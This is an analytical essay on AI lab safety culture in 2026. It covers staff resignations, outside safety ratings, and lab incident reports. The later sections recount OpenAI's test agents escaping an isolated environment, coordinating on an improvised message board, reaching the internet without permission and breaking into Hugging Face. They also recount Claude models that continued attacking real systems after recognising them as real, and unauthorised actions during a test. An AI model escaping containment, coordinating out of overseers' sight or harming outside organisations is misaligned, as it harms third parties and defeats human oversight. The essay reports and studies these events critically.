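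OpenAI is accused of having a weak safety culture, and Anthropic of racing because its people think they are the most careful. The second charge is more troubling because it could be true of a company with a good safety culture. If that is why people race, being careful does not slow them down. Several companies can believe they are the most careful at the same time, though at most one of them is right.

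Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. Coxon thought it was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reports that Coxon nevertheless considered agreements between American labs to pace development more viable than before.

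Two Anthropic employees who had stayed replied publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and had defended the RSP in 2023 as a well-designed pause, wrote that Coxon was right that staff believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for ensuring that an AI far smarter than people is safe, and is not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

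Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not accept that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. Hopkins took this as the safety chief agreeing with the man who quit over safety, which overstates how much they agreed. It is to Anthropic's credit that senior staff could write such things under their own names while the company was preparing to go public.

Other employees have complained of commercial pressure in less apocalyptic terms. Tech Brew (2026) reported that in February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety research, writing of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. Hitzig's complaint had little to do with catastrophe, which is a good reason not to treat the number of resignations as a measure of danger.

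### Biased witnesses on both sides

People who resign in protest are an unhappy minority, so their accounts probably make a company look worse than a typical colleague's would. Those who stay have the opposite bias. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. Platformer notes that their equity could be worth millions under his more commercial plans. Former employees may have interests too. Robinson hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. Leike went to a competitor.

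The extensive agreement between employees who left and those who stayed therefore matters a great deal. Hubinger and Marks had strong financial reasons to keep quiet, but still confirmed that the danger is serious, that nobody has a reliable solution and that competition drives the work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Self-selection can't explain away the claims that both groups make, though it might explain the harsher judgment that the companies are irresponsible, which comes mostly from people who have left.

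Employees know firsthand how much computing power a team received, what the exit papers said and whether anyone had time to think between launches. The critics have a good record on such matters, but their estimates of the chance of extinction deserve less deference. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and Nolan notes that it is close to the 10% the typical machine-learning researcher gave when asked in a 2022 survey about losing control of advanced AI.

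### Leaving or staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to quit. He argued that the labs' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he distrusted the reasons people give themselves for staying, because he had played down colleagues' warnings for years to continue the work he loved. Coxon had described something similar to Time, an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to do their own part safely. Bengio has an interest in their leaving, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to recruit the people he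 is addressing.

Whether leaving helps depends on who would take over the job. If every worried researcher left, the labs would keep building, with fewer people inside to object or find problems. *Openness on OpenAI* gives a modest example of the case for staying. After Leike resigned, Aaronson, a member of Superalignment, decided to spend the last months of his planned leave at OpenAI doing what he could for safety, such as moving watermarking (a hidden signal that marks text as AI-written) towards deployment. Technical work like this, or the classifiers that Anthropic's staff built for its ASL-3 safeguards, can succeed without changing a company's priorities. Changing those priorities from the inside is much harder. Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for such changes, but he had already been there for three and a half years.

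Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, and gave his reasons in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He thinks competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck. A company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, so he wants stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent checks that companies meet them. Outside evaluators still need companies' cooperation. METR could examine the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report only because Anthropic let it.

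## What outside ratings and OpenAI's July 2026 incident show

Two nonprofits grade AI companies on safety, mostly from what the companies publish. Their grades are useful for comparing policies, but are weak evidence of how staff behave when something goes wrong. Better evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later published an account of what its staff had noticed beforehand.

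### The AI Safety Index

The better-known grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, FLI staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public material and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades against fixed standards in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domains into an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

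Anthropic came first, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and no company scored above a C+. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three companies' grades are below, alongside Anthropic's earlier grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Domain | Anthropic, winter 2025 | Anthropic, summer 2026 | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Google DeepMind, summer 2026 |
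|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B- | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

All six of Anthropic's domain grades changed between the two editions, but its overall score moved by only 0.01. The overall grade also averages a B+ for what Anthropic tells the public with a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed people. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". For anyone mainly worried about catastrophic failure, the existential safety grade matters more than the overall grade, and Anthropic's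 is no higher than OpenAI's.

The safety frameworks grade is the oddest, because a company can apparently improve it while promising less. Anthropic's rose from a C+ to a B- in the same half-year in which it dropped its pause commitment. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But they judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited its provisions for outside review.

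### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, has a narrower method. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions:

- identifying risks, including ones that nobody has listed yet
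- analysing them, which includes setting a limit on how much risk is acceptable
- treating them with safeguards
- governing the whole process, through clear decision-makers, audits and board oversight

Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 100%. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths from a biological weapon or an amount of economic damage from a cyberattack. Every company scored below 25% on this criterion. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

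Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately set at a level no AI company is close to meeting. A fairer comparison is with a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion, which would score 51%. Anthropic could therefore raise its score by half just by promising things that at least one other company already promises.

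The paper gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". This matters for Anthropic because the paper scored its Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite. SaferAI later updated its ratings in July 2026.

### How much of this is culture?

SaferAI grades companies' written frameworks without measuring whether they follow them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results that its framework had promised. They also checked whether a commitment existed without judging its quality, so a company could score well for a threshold set too high to catch anything. SaferAI had also helped one of the 12 companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi, write its framework, and G42 came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check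 the scoring themselves.

FLI looks at more than documents, but it has a cause to promote. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company could have an excellent safety culture and still disagree with the statement. The indicator can't affect the results much, though, because it is one of ten in one of six domains. With equal weights, it would account for about a sixtieth of the overall grade.

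The choice of judges probably matters more. David Krueger, one of the seven judges, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's web page for the Index. A panel with milder views might have given every company better grades, but it would have had less reason to rank them differently, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades.

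SaferAI and FLI both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because FLI took its safety-framework indicators from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although FLI's reviewers did their own scoring. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while FLI put it well behind.

FLI concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is so hard to document. In Reason's terms, both groups mostly grade what a company has rather than what it is. FLI's work on whistleblowing comes closest to assessing the latter. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company investigates a report and checks that its system works. Reviewers also compared the policies with what had happened to people who spoke up, and found mismatches at OpenAI,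 Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta was the worst case and is a good reason not to infer a culture from a policy, since it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement while its written policy looked reasonable.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. AI agents running on these models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report give the following dates.

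- Late May: An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a security test and found that the agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- 5 July: After an outage, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and began to fix it. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered.
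- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its security tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.
- 19 and 20 July: OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network, linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion, and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI's main explanation is that the information did not reach the right people. This fits the events of late May and 5 July. It fits 27 June less well, because the responders that day had already connected the message board with the test, and the advice was still to let the test run. OpenAI describes the 27 June alert in its technical report but leaves it out of the 16-event timeline in its blog post.

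The gap in monitoring is also hard to excuse. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags worrying behaviour, and used it on many training runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. So the company was watching routine programming more closely than it watched models with reduced safeguards trying to hack. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

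Warnings always look clearer afterwards, and a lab that runs huge numbers of agents must see strange behaviour all the time. Staff responded to the problem on 5 July by revoking the agents' credentials and blocking the routes they knew about, and they reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. This was decent security work on a compromised service, but staff did not anticipate that the agents would look for another way out as soon as the tests resumed.

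### Did OpenAI learn from it?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted delays to its own work in response. According to Nolan (2026), it paused some AI training for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work and required monitoring whenever it tests its most capable models with access to tools.

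Under OpenAI's best reform, responders are supposed to pause an activity when the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on continuing, whereas on 27 June the test went on because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. It is uncertain whether the June alert would have been severe enough to trigger the new rule. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

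OpenAI was slower to explain itself. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding details, and that OpenAI had promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. According to CyberScoop, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to the company in August asking for more information, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The August reports answer much of that criticism because they include several facts that embarrass the company.

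Outsiders checked part of OpenAI's account. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate the technical findings, while METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own report on why the models behaved as they did. But METR and Redwood did not investigate the managers. OpenAI kept the review of its own decisions in-house and had not finished it when it published on 26 August. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on why people who had seen the signs let the tests continue, which is the most important question for safety culture.

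One can therefore read the incident as a warning that did limited harm and that OpenAI heeded. No customer data leaked, and the company ended up with better alarms. Robinson, when he resigned, read it instead as the kind of failure that a safety culture exists to prevent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took a similar view of the technical report.

The second reading has better support. Almost any company will improve its security after its agents hack another business and make the news. The harder test came in May and June, when OpenAI had near misses that nobody outside the company knew about, and it let testing continue. OpenAI therefore had some warning of the break-in, because staff had seen some of the same interactions between agents more than six weeks earlier. Perrow might still have called it a normal accident, since the agents interacted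 in ways that nobody had planned.

The Index's grades did not predict the incident. FLI's reviewers had given all three leading companies a C+ for risk assessment, and FLI's summary put OpenAI first, based on evidence gathered before the incident became public. FLI praised the breadth of OpenAI's testing and its use of outside testers, and the praise may well have been deserved. But a lab can test for many dangers and still run the tests unsafely, and none of the six risk assessment indicators covers whether a company can contain the models it is testing.

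The reviewers showed more insight in their comments than in their grades. OpenAI had told FLI that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the Index recommended assessing the risks of internal use earlier. Most of the damage in July came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided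 the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic argued that its case was quite different from OpenAI's because its models had used an open connection and had not broken out of anything. It therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also said it had found them through a "proactive" review, but that description is generous, since the review started two days after OpenAI's public embarrassment and the earliest incident dated from April. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress criticised Anthropic for missing that incident for about three months and for refusing to give them information they had requested.

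Anthropic's claim about alignment was also too favourable. In all four runs of one test, an older model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic revised its view on 31 August. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes it as blaming a failure of operational security and "two alignment issues", namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company deserves credit for giving a second account that was less flattering than its first.

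Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security and paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan reports that this pause also followed a separate incident in which one of Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Axios adds that Anthropic suspended outside security testing of pre-release models and briefly suspended its own.

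Anthropic's staff found these failures themselves, but only after OpenAI's incident prompted them to look. Both labs had assumed that their test environments were sealed, and neither monitored the tests closely enough to find out promptly that they weren't. This makes it hard to blame the July incident on something peculiar to OpenAI. The main difference is that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs, while there is no evidence that Anthropic's had.

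### The European Commission's inquiries

In October 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the breaches, including whether any of the affected organisations were in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

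It isn't clear that the Act applies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers disputed its reach in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the Commission could punish a company for harm done by a model it had released, but not for a break-in by one it was still testing.
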